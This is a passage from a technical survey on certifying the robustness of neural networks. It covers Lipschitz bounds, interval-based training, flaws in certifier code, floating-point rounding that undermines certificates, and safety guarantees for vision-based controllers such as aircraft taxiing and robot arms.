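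The same verifiers do much better when each pixel's change is limited separately. *Clip-and-Verify* includes results for adversarially trained versions of CNN-A and CNN-B on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2 grey levels. β-CROWN verified 45.5% of the images for CNN-A, against an attack limit of 50%, and 47% for CNN-B, against 65%. On Chiu and colleagues' l2 balls, it verified 20% and 3%, against attack limits of 55.5% and 59.5%. The networks were also trained differently, but the box around the ball is the obvious reason for so large a loss.

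Lipschitz regularisation could make verification with SDP-CROWN easier in a way that does not depend on unstable neurons. The method needs a ball that contains all the pre-activations of each layer, and it can compute the ball's radius by multiplying the input radius by the spectral norms of the layers so far. Penalising those norms directly shrinks the balls. The experiment cannot show how much this helps, because all nine networks were trained with the penalty. It does show that Lipschitz-regularised networks can be verified well in l2 with a suitable verifier, and that standard bound propagation fails on most of them.

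### Lipschitz methods and interval-based training

Interval-based certified training uses interval bound propagation during training. It places a box around each training image, computes the range of every output over that box, and adds a loss that falls as the ranges narrow. In Lin and colleagues' version, this loss is the width of the output ranges. Training then favours weights for which interval analysis is accurate, just as penalising the product bound favours weights for which that bound is accurate.

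Lin and colleagues combined the interval loss with their sign penalty. They chose pixel changes that made verification neither trivial nor impossible. For the MNIST networks, these were 25, 20 and 15 grey levels with the interval loss and 20, 15 and 8 without it. The larger changes suggest that interval training made the networks more robust, easier to verify, or both, although the team chose the levels by hand. On CIFAR-10, the robustness benefit was smaller.

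The two approaches differ mainly in the shape of the region they work with. Interval analysis uses boxes, which suit l∞, while products of spectral norms use balls, which suit l2. In the two-neuron example at (1, 1), interval analysis proves robustness up to 0.25, the true l∞ distance to the boundary. For l2 it has to enclose the ball in a box, so it again proves robustness only up to 0.25, although the true l2 distance is 0.354.

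For images, the factor of √n between the two norms makes a guarantee in one weak in the other:

| Guarantee | What it implies in the other norm |
|---|---|
| MNIST, l2 radius 1.58 | 0.056 per pixel, or 14 grey levels |
| MNIST, 0.1 per pixel | l2 radius 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 radius 36/255 | 0.65 grey levels per colour value |
| CIFAR-10, 2 grey levels per colour value | l2 radius 2/255 |

An l2 certificate on MNIST would need a radius of 2.8 to guarantee robustness to a change of 0.1 in every pixel, but Leino and colleagues used 1.58. Conversely, a proof for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel guarantees robustness only within an l2 radius of 0.1, about a sixteenth of theirs.

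Using a Lipschitz bound in l∞ from the start does not solve the problem. With Kuang and colleagues' l∞ penalty, only 17% of MNIST images had a certificate for changes of 0.031 per pixel. For Liu and colleagues' consistency-trained networks, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for about 97% of images at 0.1. This is not a controlled comparison of training methods, because those networks had convolutional layers and each proof took several seconds, but it does show that a verifier working with boxes can prove far more in l∞ than the l∞ product bound has.

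None of these experiments trains the same network once with a Lipschitz penalty and once with an interval loss, then verifies both versions in the l∞ and l2 norms. On the present evidence, the choice of training method and verifier should depend on how the disturbance is limited. If the limit applies to each pixel, interval-based or consistency training with a bound-propagation verifier has the better record. If it applies to the total l2 change, a Lipschitz penalty suits the task. The product bound can then certify some images quickly, and SDP-CROWN, or BM-Full if the network is very small, can be tried on the rest.

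The choice of norm matters less when the image is small. The taxiing network has 128 pixels, so √n is 11.3, compared with 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image. A change of 0.028 in every pixel, the size that steered the aircraft off the taxiway, fits inside an l2 ball of radius 0.32.

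## Whether the certificates hold for the running program

A certificate can be wrong even if the theorem about Lipschitz bounds behind it is correct. The program that computes the certificate may contain a mistake, and the network runs in rounded arithmetic, while the theorem assumes exact real numbers. Recent work has dealt with both problems for simple networks in 32-bit arithmetic, but not yet in the lower-precision formats that small devices often use.

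### Mistakes in the certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, describe three flaws in the code that Leino and colleagues released for GloRo.

One flaw is in power iteration, which estimates a layer's norm and divides a vector by its length at every step. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds 10⁻⁹ to the length. If a layer's weights are very small, the true length can be far below 10⁻⁹, so the vector shrinks from step to step and the estimated norm comes out much too low. Tobler and colleagues exploited this by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer in an ordinary MNIST network and doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's function unchanged. The certifier then reported a verified accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the images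 it had certified.

The code also certified, at any radius, any input whose class scores were all equal, although such an input lies on the decision boundary. It computed a Lipschitz bound of zero for a network with weights near the smallest magnitude that a 32-bit float can represent.

These flaws arise only with unusual weights or inputs, so they do not suggest that GloRo's published results are wrong. They matter most when someone else supplies the network and has a reason to make it look robust.

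### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier. The programmer states what each routine requires and guarantees, and Dafny checks a proof that the code meets the statement. The certifier works as follows:

1. It bounds the norm of each hidden layer's weight matrix by Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.
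2. For each pair of classes, it multiplies these norms together and then by the length of the difference between the two classes' output weights. This gives a Lipschitz bound L for the gap between the two scores.
3. It certifies a prediction at radius ε if the winning score leads every other score by more than that pair's L·ε.

The first two steps run once per network and the third once per prediction. All the numbers are exact fractions. To keep the fractions short, Gram iteration cuts them to 16 decimal places and adds an upper bound on the resulting error. Square roots are computed with a method that approaches the root from above.

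Dafny's proof covers the code of all three steps. If the program certifies an input's scores at ε, no input within ε of that input gets a different label. The proof takes some standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, such as that the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm. It also depends on Dafny being correct.

The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU classifiers without biases, and only input changes measured in the l2 norm. Tobler and colleagues expect biases to be straightforward to add. A position estimator would need a different final check, because the proved property concerns labels.

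They trained three networks with GloRo's method and certified the full test sets:

| Data | Hidden neurons | l2 radius | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy | Time for the Lipschitz bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 in 8 layers | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,664 in 12 layers | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 in 8 layers | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

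Each prediction then takes about 8 milliseconds to certify. The machine-checked proof reduces accuracy very little, since the verified figures are at most 0.22 percentage points below those from Leino and colleagues' code on the same networks. The CIFAR-10 figure is low because it is hard to train a fully connected ReLU network to be both accurate and robust on colour photographs.

### False certificates from rounding

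Dafny's proof still assumes that the network's arithmetic is exact. In practice, networks usually use a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits: 11 in float16, 24 in float32 and 53 in float64. The computer rounds each result to the nearest number it can store, with a relative error of at most u, which is 2⁻¹¹, 2⁻²⁴ or 2⁻⁵³ respectively. Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In float32, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first.

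Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be sound for a network in exact arithmetic and still miss outputs that the deployed network produces. None of the verifiers they tested, including β-CROWN, covered every possible output.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that the slack in a global Lipschitz bound, which usually understates robustness, is not always enough to absorb rounding errors. Starting from a test image, Murray's search moved to the decision boundary and looked there for an input that Tobler and colleagues' program certified at ε and a second input within ε of it that the running network labelled differently. It found such pairs for all three networks, even in float64. The radii were far too small to matter in practice in float32, but on MNIST they were large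 enough to matter in float16.

Murray also built networks whose certificates fail at ordinary radii in float32. Every neuron in the last hidden layer has a bias of at least a million, and the output biases cancel these exactly in real arithmetic. The Lipschitz bounds don't depend on biases, so they stay the same. But float32 numbers are 1/16 apart just below a million and 1/4 apart near four million, so adding the large biases rounds away fine detail in the activations. A search found false certificates for 24 MNIST, 204 Fashion-MNIST and 370 CIFAR-10 test images. Ordinary training would not produce such a network, but the example shows that a small Lipschitz bound does not limit rounding error.

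### Subtracting a rounding allowance

Murray's correction follows two quantities through the network. One, r, is an upper limit on the length of a layer's exact output. The other, D, limits how far the rounded output can be from the exact one. Both must hold for every input within ε of x, so they start at r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε and D₀ = 0. For a ReLU layer with weights W, biases b and n inputs, they become

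r_new = ‖W‖·r + ‖b‖

D_new = (‖W‖ + κ·‖|W|‖)·D + κ·‖|W|‖·r + u·‖b‖

Here |W| is the matrix of absolute weights, and κ = (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 is the worst relative error from adding up n products and a bias. The first part of D_new is the earlier error, amplified by the layer. The rest is the layer's own rounding. (A further term, for numbers near the bottom of the format's range, is usually negligible.)

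The value of κ explains why float16 is so much worse:

| Inputs to the layer | κ in float64 | κ in float32 | κ in float16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0008% | 6.5% |
| 784 | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.005% | 47% |
| 3,072 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.02% | 348% |

A similar formula for the last layer turns D and r into a limit E on the error in the margin. The certificate has to subtract E twice, because the program sees only a rounded margin m at x, and the margin at the disturbed input is rounded too. The prediction is certified if, for every rival class,

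m − L·ε − E(at x) − E(within ε of x) > 0

A separate check ensures that no number overflows the format. The result holds for any order of summation, but only for activations that add no rounding of their own, such as ReLU, the absolute value or a clipped ReLU whose threshold the format can store. This excludes tanh, sigmoid and the cosine–sine pair.

The two-neuron example, y = ReLU(2·x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂) − 3, shows the size of the correction. Let "clear" be a second class whose score is always 0, so that y is the margin. At the input (1, 1) the margin is 1 and L is 2.83. In float16 the formulas give E = 0.020 at x and 0.020 + 0.013·ε within the ball. The condition becomes

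1 − 2.83·ε − 0.040 − 0.013·ε > 0

and the certified radius falls from 0.354 to 0.338. In float32 the allowance is about 8,000 times smaller, and the radius falls by only 0.000002.

The allowance is conservative. Multiplying by 1 or 2 is exact in binary, so the only rounding near this input comes from one addition and changes y by at most 0.002.

### What the correction costs

Murray's certifier rejected all the false certificates the searches had found. The table shows its verified accuracy in float32, as a percentage. EMNIST-ByClass is a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, and its network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network.

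| Data | Exact arithmetic | Worst-case allowance | Allowance with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

Running the network on the same image in float64, where rounding error is negligible, measures the actual size of each layer's output. These measurements can replace much of the worst-case estimate. This is practical for a test set before deployment, but less so on the device.

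CIFAR-10 loses so many certified inputs because its images have large norms compared with the certified change. On average, r₀ is 207 times ε, against 35 times for the handwritten characters. Widening the network also increases the loss. On a physics data set with 28 inputs, the loss in certified inputs rose from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points when the hidden layers were widened from 128 to 1,024 neurons.

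Bound propagation can lose even more verified accuracy. Murray adapted the verifier DeepPoly to allow for float32 rounding in the network's multiplications. For changes limited per pixel, verified accuracy fell from 49.4% to 17.5% on Fashion-MNIST and from 41.3% to 3.0% on CIFAR-10, but only from 97.1% to 96.7% on MNIST. These figures may understate the loss because the adapted verifier does not fully allow for rounding in the additions.

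The corrected certifier is also much faster than the Dafny one, taking 20 seconds instead of 19 hours to compute the CIFAR-10 bounds, because it runs Gram iteration in float64 and bounds the rounding error of that calculation too. But it offers a different kind of assurance, because Murray checked the theorems in Rocq, a proof assistant, while the certifier itself is a Python program without a proof. Its exact-arithmetic part reproduces the Dafny program's outputs on the three shared networks, which is good evidence that this part is correct, but the rest could still contain mistakes.

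### Whether smaller weights or capped activations help

Smaller weight norms reduce r, D and E. They also reduce L and usually the margin, so E alone gives too favourable a picture. If L is the product bound and the biases are negligible, dividing the certification condition by L gives approximately

certified radius ≈ m/L − 2·‖x‖·(κ₁·ρ₁ + κ₂·ρ₂ + …)

with one term per layer, where ρ is the ratio ‖|W|‖/‖W‖. (In the last layer, ρ compares the absolute weights of the two classes with the difference between their weights.) Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant changes no ρ, so shrinking them does not reduce the radius lost to rounding. Lipschitz regularisation helps if it increases m/L, which leaves more radius to lose.

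It could also do some harm by increasing ρ. For a hidden layer, ρ is 1 if no weight is negative, but with mixed signs it can be as large as √n for a square matrix with n rows. The product penalty favours matrices that stretch all directions about equally, and when these are dense they tend to have a large ρ. Lin and colleagues' penalty on negative weights should lower ρ. Nobody seems to have measured either penalty's effect on rounding certificates.

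Capping activations has a limited effect on the formula. Murray's expression for r does not account for a cap, but the theorem holds with any valid limit on the length of a layer's output. For k neurons capped at θ, that length is at most θ·√k. If this is smaller than r, using it instead lowers the bound on new rounding error in the next layer. It does not lower the bound on the first layer's error, which depends on the input, or reduce the amplification of earlier errors.

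In the example, a ceiling of 1.5 lowers r after the first layer from 2.83 to 2.12 and E at (1, 1) from 0.020 to 0.018. But the margin falls from 1 to 0.5, so the rounding allowance takes up a larger share of it.

### Low-precision hardware

In float16, Murray's method certified no test input on any network because the worst-case allowance is larger than the networks' margins. This does not mean that the networks misbehave in float16.

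A much smaller network may have the same problem. If a fully connected classifier took the taxiing network's 128 pixels as input, and the pixels had a root-mean-square value of 0.5, ‖x‖ would be 5.7. The first layer alone would then reduce the radius m/L by at least 2 × 0.065 × 5.7, or about 0.74. By comparison, the disturbance that steered Julian and colleagues' aircraft off the taxiway had an l2 length of at most 0.32. In float32, the reduction would be below 0.0001.

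Much of the 6.5% κ for float16 comes from adding up many products in 16 bits. Some accelerators multiply float16 numbers but add the products in float32. If only each neuron's final result were rounded to float16, κ would be about 0.05%. The present theorem does not cover such chips, and Murray leaves this case and other hardware-specific kernels to future work.

Many embedded processors instead use fixed-point numbers, which are evenly spaced. Szász and colleagues mention them as an alternative with a bounded rounding error. This error is at most half a step, whatever the size of the number, so a certificate needs a different allowance from Murray's. A lower ceiling on activations reduces the error by making the steps smaller. With eight bits, the steps are 0.024 over the range 0 to 6 and 0.006 over 0 to 1.5. Klachko and colleagues' analogue chip benefited from clipping for a similar reason.

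The required precision can also be worked out from the error a system can tolerate. Teuber (*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, 2025) computed such tolerances for cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance, then used them to build fixed-point implementations that mix several precisions.

The certifier has to use the weights stored on the device, whatever their format. Rounding trained weights to eight bits changes the network's norms and margins, so a Lipschitz bound computed from the original weights may be too small for the rounded network.

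## What the guarantees give a system that acts on perception

A certificate limits how far a network's output can move. Whether that limit keeps a vehicle on its track also depends on the controller, how the vehicle responds, and whether the certificate covers the disturbances that will affect the camera. Research on whole systems has mostly used other tools. Of the training methods below, only one uses Lipschitz regularisation and none uses neuron clipping.

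### From pixels to steering

The taxiing task is simple enough to follow a disturbance from the image to the wheels. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied the small taxiing controller of Julian and colleagues. Its network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ, and the controller then sets the steering angle

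φ = −0.74·p − 0.44·θ

Suppose p is in metres, the angles are in degrees, and the pair of estimates has an l2 Lipschitz constant of L = 2. Suppose also that a disturbance changes each of the 128 pixels of a 16×8 image by at most 0.01.

1. **Pixels.** The l2 size of the disturbance is at most 0.01 × √128 = 0.113.
2. **Estimate.** The pair (p, θ) moves by at most 2 × 0.113 = 0.226, so the position estimate changes by at most 0.226 metres.
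3. **Steering.** A change of length 0.226 in (p, θ) alters φ by at most √(0.74² + 0.44²) × 0.226 = 0.195 degrees.
4. **Motion.** If the disturbance stays constant, the aircraft settles where the commanded steering angle is zero. That point is at most 0.195/0.74 = 0.26 metres from where the aircraft would otherwise have settled.

A disturbance that varies over time can do little more harm than a constant one, because this control loop hardly overshoots. With a taxiing speed of 5 metres per second and the equations of motion simplified for small angles, the worst case is about 0.27 metres.

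Step 3 may overstate the effect because it assumes that the errors in position and heading combine in the most harmful way. The steering law is linear, so it can be merged into the network's last layer. The exact Lipschitz constant of the merged network never gives a larger bound than step 3, and may give a smaller one.

The same calculation can be done in reverse to set a target for L in training. The attack that steered Julian and colleagues' aircraft off the taxiway changed each pixel by 0.028, an l2 size of 0.32. The taxiway's edge is 10 metres from the centre line. If the network's clean estimates were exact, an L below about 26 would prevent any attack of this size from steering an aircraft off the taxiway if it started on the centre line. Clean errors lower this limit somewhat. It is still far above the 0.5 that an accurate estimator needed in the earlier example, where one metre of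 sideways movement changed the image by 2, so limiting L enough to rule out these attacks need not make the estimator inaccurate.

### Why a bounded change is not a bounded error

Let x be the clean image, x′ the disturbed one and p the aircraft's true position. The error in the estimate p̂(x′) has two parts:

p̂(x′) − p = [p̂(x′) − p̂(x)] + [p̂(x) − p]

The Lipschitz bound limits only the first bracket, here to 0.226 metres. The second bracket is the network's error on the clean image. If that error is 0.5 metres, the total error can reach 0.726 metres.

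Analysis of the weights alone cannot bound the second bracket, because the true position is not part of the network. The bracket depends on how runways look from a given place, and only labelled images or a model of the camera and scene can supply that information. Testing on labelled images measures the error on those images and gives a statistical estimate of the error on similar ones.

### Pixel-by-pixel proofs for driving networks

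In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues at Maynooth University tried to prove the bounded-change property for a network that outputs the coordinates of a track's centre in an image. They photographed a track of toy road plates with the camera of a small robot car and used 385 labelled images, reduced to 112×112 greyscale pixels. The network has two convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, with about 234,000 parameters and 16,000 ReLU neurons.

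The team trained the network once on the data alone and once with differentiable logic, which turns a logical requirement into an extra loss. For each image, an attack searched for a nearby input that violated the requirement, and the extra loss penalised the violation. Training with this loss made the network satisfy the requirement much more often under attack. It used neither a Lipschitz penalty nor clipping.

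Proving the property was much harder:

| Tool | Outcome |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Unsuitable for a regression network without changes |
| ERAN | "Unknown" |
| Reluplex and BaB | Could not process some of the network's operations |
| nnenum | Stopped with an error |
| NNV | Gave bounds, but very wide ones |

When every pixel could change by 0.001, NNV placed the horizontal coordinate between 9 and 107 for the ordinary network and between 8 and 107 for the one trained with logic. At 0.01, the range covered the whole image for both networks. Bukhari and colleagues read these results as a sign that the network is sensitive to its input, but loose bounds could equally explain them.

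A Lipschitz certificate might have done better here. A change of 0.001 in each of 12,544 pixels has an l2 size of 0.112, almost the same as in the taxiing calculation. NNV's range allows the horizontal coordinate to move by at least 49 pixels from its clean value, so a Lipschitz bound below about 430 pixels per unit of image change would give a narrower range. The product bound also handles the layers that cause trouble for verifiers, because neither max-pooling over separate 2×2 blocks, which keeps the largest value in each block, nor the final tanh can increase the l2 size of a change. The study reports no Lipschitz bound, so it is unknown whether the network's bound is below 430.

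Networks for real dashcam pictures are harder still. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, used two networks of six layers each on colour frames of 240×320 pixels. One estimates the probabilities of a red light and of a stopped car ahead. The other estimates the probabilities that the vehicle should brake or accelerate. A symbolic component combines these four outputs into the probability that the vehicle obeys two rules, namely that it brakes for a red light or a car and that it either brakes or accelerates but not both:

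P(rules hold) = (1 − P(car)) · (1 − P(red)) · P(accelerate) + P(brake)

The formula contains only additions, subtractions and multiplications, so a verifier can treat it as extra layers on top of the networks. Manginas and colleagues used interval bound propagation and counted a frame as robust if the probability provably stayed above 0.5. The grey levels in the table are based on the assumption that pixel values run from 0 to 1.

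| Change per colour value | In grey levels out of 255 | l2 size | Frames proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 0.026 | 0.048 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0% |

Even the largest change is about a quarter of one grey level, less than the rounding error of an ordinary 8-bit image. The proofs took under 0.1 seconds per frame, so computing time was not the obstacle. The networks had only ordinary supervised training, with nothing to keep the interval bounds tight, so the collapse is weak evidence about how often they would really fail. Manginas and colleagues expect certified training to allow much larger changes.

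The property has a limitation similar to that of the bounded-change property. The formula measures whether the networks' outputs are consistent with the rules, not whether the road is clear, so it gives a probability of 1 even if both networks fail to detect a red light and the second one selects acceleration.

### A Lipschitz penalty on the controller

*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses Lipschitz regularisation as its main measure. Behaviour cloning trains a network to imitate an expert controller from recorded pairs of situations and actions. The inputs in this paper are simulator readings, such as joint angles and speeds, rather than images.

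Each layer has a trainable cap on the l∞ norm of its weight matrix, and the program rescales the weights to match the cap. The product of the caps is then a Lipschitz bound for the network, and the penalty is

λ · max(product of the caps − target, 0)

The penalty disappears once the bound reaches the target, so training does not make the network smoother than necessary. The team used λ = 0.001 for all four tasks below, with targets of 50, 30, 5 and 10 respectively. The scores are average rewards, and the "disturbed" scores are those under the strongest of three kinds of disturbance to the readings. The disturbances had a size of 0.03 in the first three tasks and 0.10 in CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart.

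| Task | Ordinary, clean | Penalised, clean | Ordinary, disturbed | Penalised, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,340 | 3,330 | 889 | 1,094 |
| Walker2D | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5,399 | 5,313 | 2,348 | 3,548 |
| CartPole | 483 | 473 | 186 | 207 |

The penalty reduced scores only slightly in clean conditions and raised them under the strongest disturbance, although scores varied a lot between runs. In Walker2D, the standard deviation under attack was about 1,600 for both networks. Wu and colleagues also found that setting the target too small reduced performance even without noise.

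They proved a theorem that carries the Lipschitz bound through to the reward, which is the kind of argument a whole system needs. For a controller that chooses its actions at random, as in CartPole, the total reward falls by at most

R · L · ε / (1 − γ)²

R is the largest reward per step, and γ < 1 is the discount applied to later rewards. L here applies to the action probabilities. In CartPole, R is 1 and there are two possible actions, and the paper's conversion from the network's bound of 10 gives L = 20. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, and ε = 0.1, the limit on the loss is 20,000. The total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee in this case.

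The version for controllers with fixed responses assumes that a small change in the situation or action causes only a small change in the probabilities of what happens next, measured by total variation distance. The simulated walkers do not meet this assumption because their physics is deterministic, and two different outcomes that are each certain have a total variation distance of 1, however close together they are. The experiments are therefore evidence that the penalty helps a controller in practice, but they lack a useful guarantee on the reward. The taxiing calculation gave a much smaller limit because it used the actual equations of motion instead of general worst-case constants.

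### Why pixel balls miss fog, glare and moved cameras

All the guarantees so far apply to inputs within a fixed distance of a clean one. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, object that such a distance describes real visual changes poorly. Turning a camera slightly can alter every pixel, and a distance large enough to include the new image allows so many other changes that the bound becomes useless.

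For example, suppose a 16×8 image contains a white vertical line, one pixel wide, on a black background. If the line moves sideways by one pixel, eight pixels drop from 1 to 0 and eight others rise from 0 to 1, so the l2 norm of the change is √16 = 4. With L = 2, the bound allows the position estimate to change by up to 8 metres, on a runway whose edge is 10 metres from its centre line.

Fog mixes every pixel with a similar shade of grey. If a fifth of each pixel's value comes from the fog, and pixels typically differ from the fog's shade by 0.5, each changes by about 0.1. That is ten times the disturbance in the first calculation, so the bound is 2.26 metres. Glare may affect only part of the picture but turn that part white, which can give an even larger change.

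The ball excludes images taken on an ordinary foggy morning, but it is also too permissive. Most images inside it are noise patterns that no lens or weather would produce. The bound has to cover the worst of them, so a proof can fail because of an image the camera will never take.

Processing removes some changes before they reach the network. The taxiing system shifts the pixel values of each picture so that their average is 0.5, which removes a uniform increase in brightness. But processing may also amplify some changes, so a certificate for the 16×8 picture does not automatically cover the original camera frame.

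Pixel balls suit sensor noise, rounding, compression errors and deliberate attacks on the digital image, and they need no model of the scene. For larger visual changes, the alternatives replace the ball with a description of the images the camera could take.

### Generated images as the input set

Katz and colleagues used a generator, a network that produces an image from a short list of numbers. These numbers are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two latent variables that represent other variation, such as the visibility of the centre-line dashes. They trained the generator on 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of runway. Many verifiers work only on simple ReLU networks, so the researchers trained a ReLU network with four layers of 256 neurons to imitate the generator.

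Joining this generator to the taxiing network gives a single network that goes from four numbers to the estimates, and from there to the steering angle. The proof then avoids the 128-dimensional space of images:

1. Divide all positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles over all states in the cell and all latent values.
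3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach in the next time step.
4. Repeat the third step to see which cells remain reachable and whether any lie off the runway.

Katz and colleagues used a modified version of DeepZ that splits the four-dimensional input region until its bounds are accurate. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position across its width if the heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that, from any position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The only starting points on the runway without a guarantee were near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.

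This guarantee covers the whole control loop, and the team did not report using Lipschitz regularisation or clipping to get it. The network's small size and the reduction to four inputs helped.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The attack that drove the same controller off the taxiway used images with noise that the generator cannot produce, so it does not contradict the proof. Katz and colleagues proposed, as future work, combining such noise with the generated variation.

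The guarantee also depends on how well the generator covers real images. For each training image, the team used a verifier to find the distance to the nearest generated image, where a distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from black to white. Using this test, they found that another version of the generator left out large parts of the centre-line markings. They also found strange artefacts near the limits of the latent variables and narrowed the variables' range from ±1 to ±0.8. Even if every training image is close to a generated one, the next real image may not be, especially in different weather.

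A Lipschitz bound L could help close this gap. If every real image lies within a distance r of a generated image for the same state, the network's estimates for the two differ by at most L·r. Widening the estimates by L·r before step 2 computes the steering angles would make the proof cover the real images too. With L = 2 and r = 0.5, the position estimate would need an extra metre on either side. With a smaller L, the same margin would allow a less accurate generator.

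Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, state a similar assumption explicitly. Their theorem requires every real image to be within ε of some generated image for the same state, and the verifier adds a margin of ε around each generated image. They do not report a measured value of ε. If the assumption fails, the theorem no longer guarantees that the proof applies to images from the real camera.

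Their main contribution is to train controllers for this sort of proof. The controllers are dense networks that take 8×16 grey images, and the generators have ten latent variables. Training starts from a controller that already works and adds two losses. The first keeps the new controller's actions close to the old one's. The second comes from α,β-CROWN's upper and lower bounds on a quantity such as the distance from the lane centre over K steps:

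safety loss = (|upper bound| + |lower bound|) / (K − 1)

The program chooses difficult starting states more often and gradually increases K. The loss acts directly on the range of states the vehicle might reach, so it can reduce both real deviations and looseness in the verifier's bounds. It does not limit the network's Lipschitz constant, and the method does not clip neurons.

The resulting guarantee is partly statistical. The team sampled 2,000 starting states and, for each, tried to prove safety over all latent values. If a share v of the proofs succeeds, then with 95% confidence the probability that a new starting state is safe is at least

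v − √(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 2,000)) = v − 0.030

The guaranteed probability is therefore 97% even if all 2,000 proofs succeed. Ma and colleagues tested the method on simulated aircraft taxiing, simulated lane following and a small physical racing car. They report that it gave considerably higher guaranteed probabilities than three other methods of training safe controllers, with similar driving performance. They list the low image resolution and the small number of latent variables as limitations.

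### Geometric transformations and moved cameras

Estornell and colleagues point out that proofs based on a generator may not cover every true image, because the generator is itself a trained network. They instead use explicit geometry to describe how the image changes. They divide the scene into separate objects and give each one a transformation that depends on the system's state. For a robot with two linked arms, the first arm's part of the image rotates with that arm's angle. The second arm's part also rotates, and it moves with the end of the first arm.

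The method bounds each pixel above and below, over a range of angles, by linear functions of the transformation's parameters. It combines the objects into one picture and passes the bounds through the controller and the equations of motion. The result encloses every state the system could reach.

Keeping the parameters in the bounds matters because neighbouring pixels change together. Suppose that a bright line moves from pixel 5 to pixel 6 by a fraction s of a pixel. The two pixels then have the values 1 − s and s, and an estimator that computes

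5·(1 − s) + 6·s = 5 + s

correctly finds the line between 5 and 6. If a verifier lets each pixel take any value from 0 to 1 independently, it can conclude only that the estimate lies between 0 and 11. A Lipschitz bound does no better. The estimator's slopes are 5 and 6, so L = √61 = 7.81, and a full movement of the line changes the image by √2. The bound on the change is 11, although the estimate moves by only 1.

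Estornell and colleagues demonstrated the method on CartPole, Pendulum and the two-armed Acrobot. These are standard control exercises with simple drawn scenes, so a person can specify each object's outline and movement. A real road is much harder to describe exactly because it has shadows, reflections and hidden surfaces that come into view when the camera moves.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, dealt with a moved camera on a robot arm without modelling the scene. (This is a different team from the one that trained clipped networks in 2021.) The camera could turn by up to 1 degree about each axis and shift by up to 1 millimetre along each. A large image network, ResNet18, turns the picture into features, and a further layer reduces these to 32 numbers. Training changes only the small ReLU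 network that turns the 32 numbers into movements.

Before training, the team measured how far camera movements shift the 32 numbers in 180 held-out situations and chose a box large enough to contain 95% of the shifts. Training then passes the whole box through the small network as a zonotope, a shape that can represent how errors in different coordinates depend on each other. The loss grows when the resulting range of movements is wider than a target. Like a local Lipschitz penalty, this set-based training discourages large output changes within a region, but it limits the total width of the output range instead of the steepest slope. It does not use clipping.

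The table gives the limit on the change in the robot's commands at the 99% level for one task, putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. Each column is a separate training run.

| Training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.231 | 0.181 | 0.191 |
| Matching actions between camera views | 0.220 | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| Adversarial training | 0.173 | 0.138 | 0.114 |
| Set-based training | 0.111 | 0.113 | 0.077 |

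In the first run, the adversarially trained robot did not reach the required success rate of 85%. Set-based training reached it in all three runs. Across ten tasks, however, set-based training reached it in only three, while training with image augmentation alone reached it in one.

The 99% limit comes from conformal calibration, a statistical method. The team drew a random camera position for each of 200 starting situations, recorded the largest change in the robot's commands, and used the second-largest of the 200 results as the limit. For a new situation and a new camera position from the same distributions, the change has at least a 99% probability of staying within this limit. The guarantee does not cover the worst camera position within the range.

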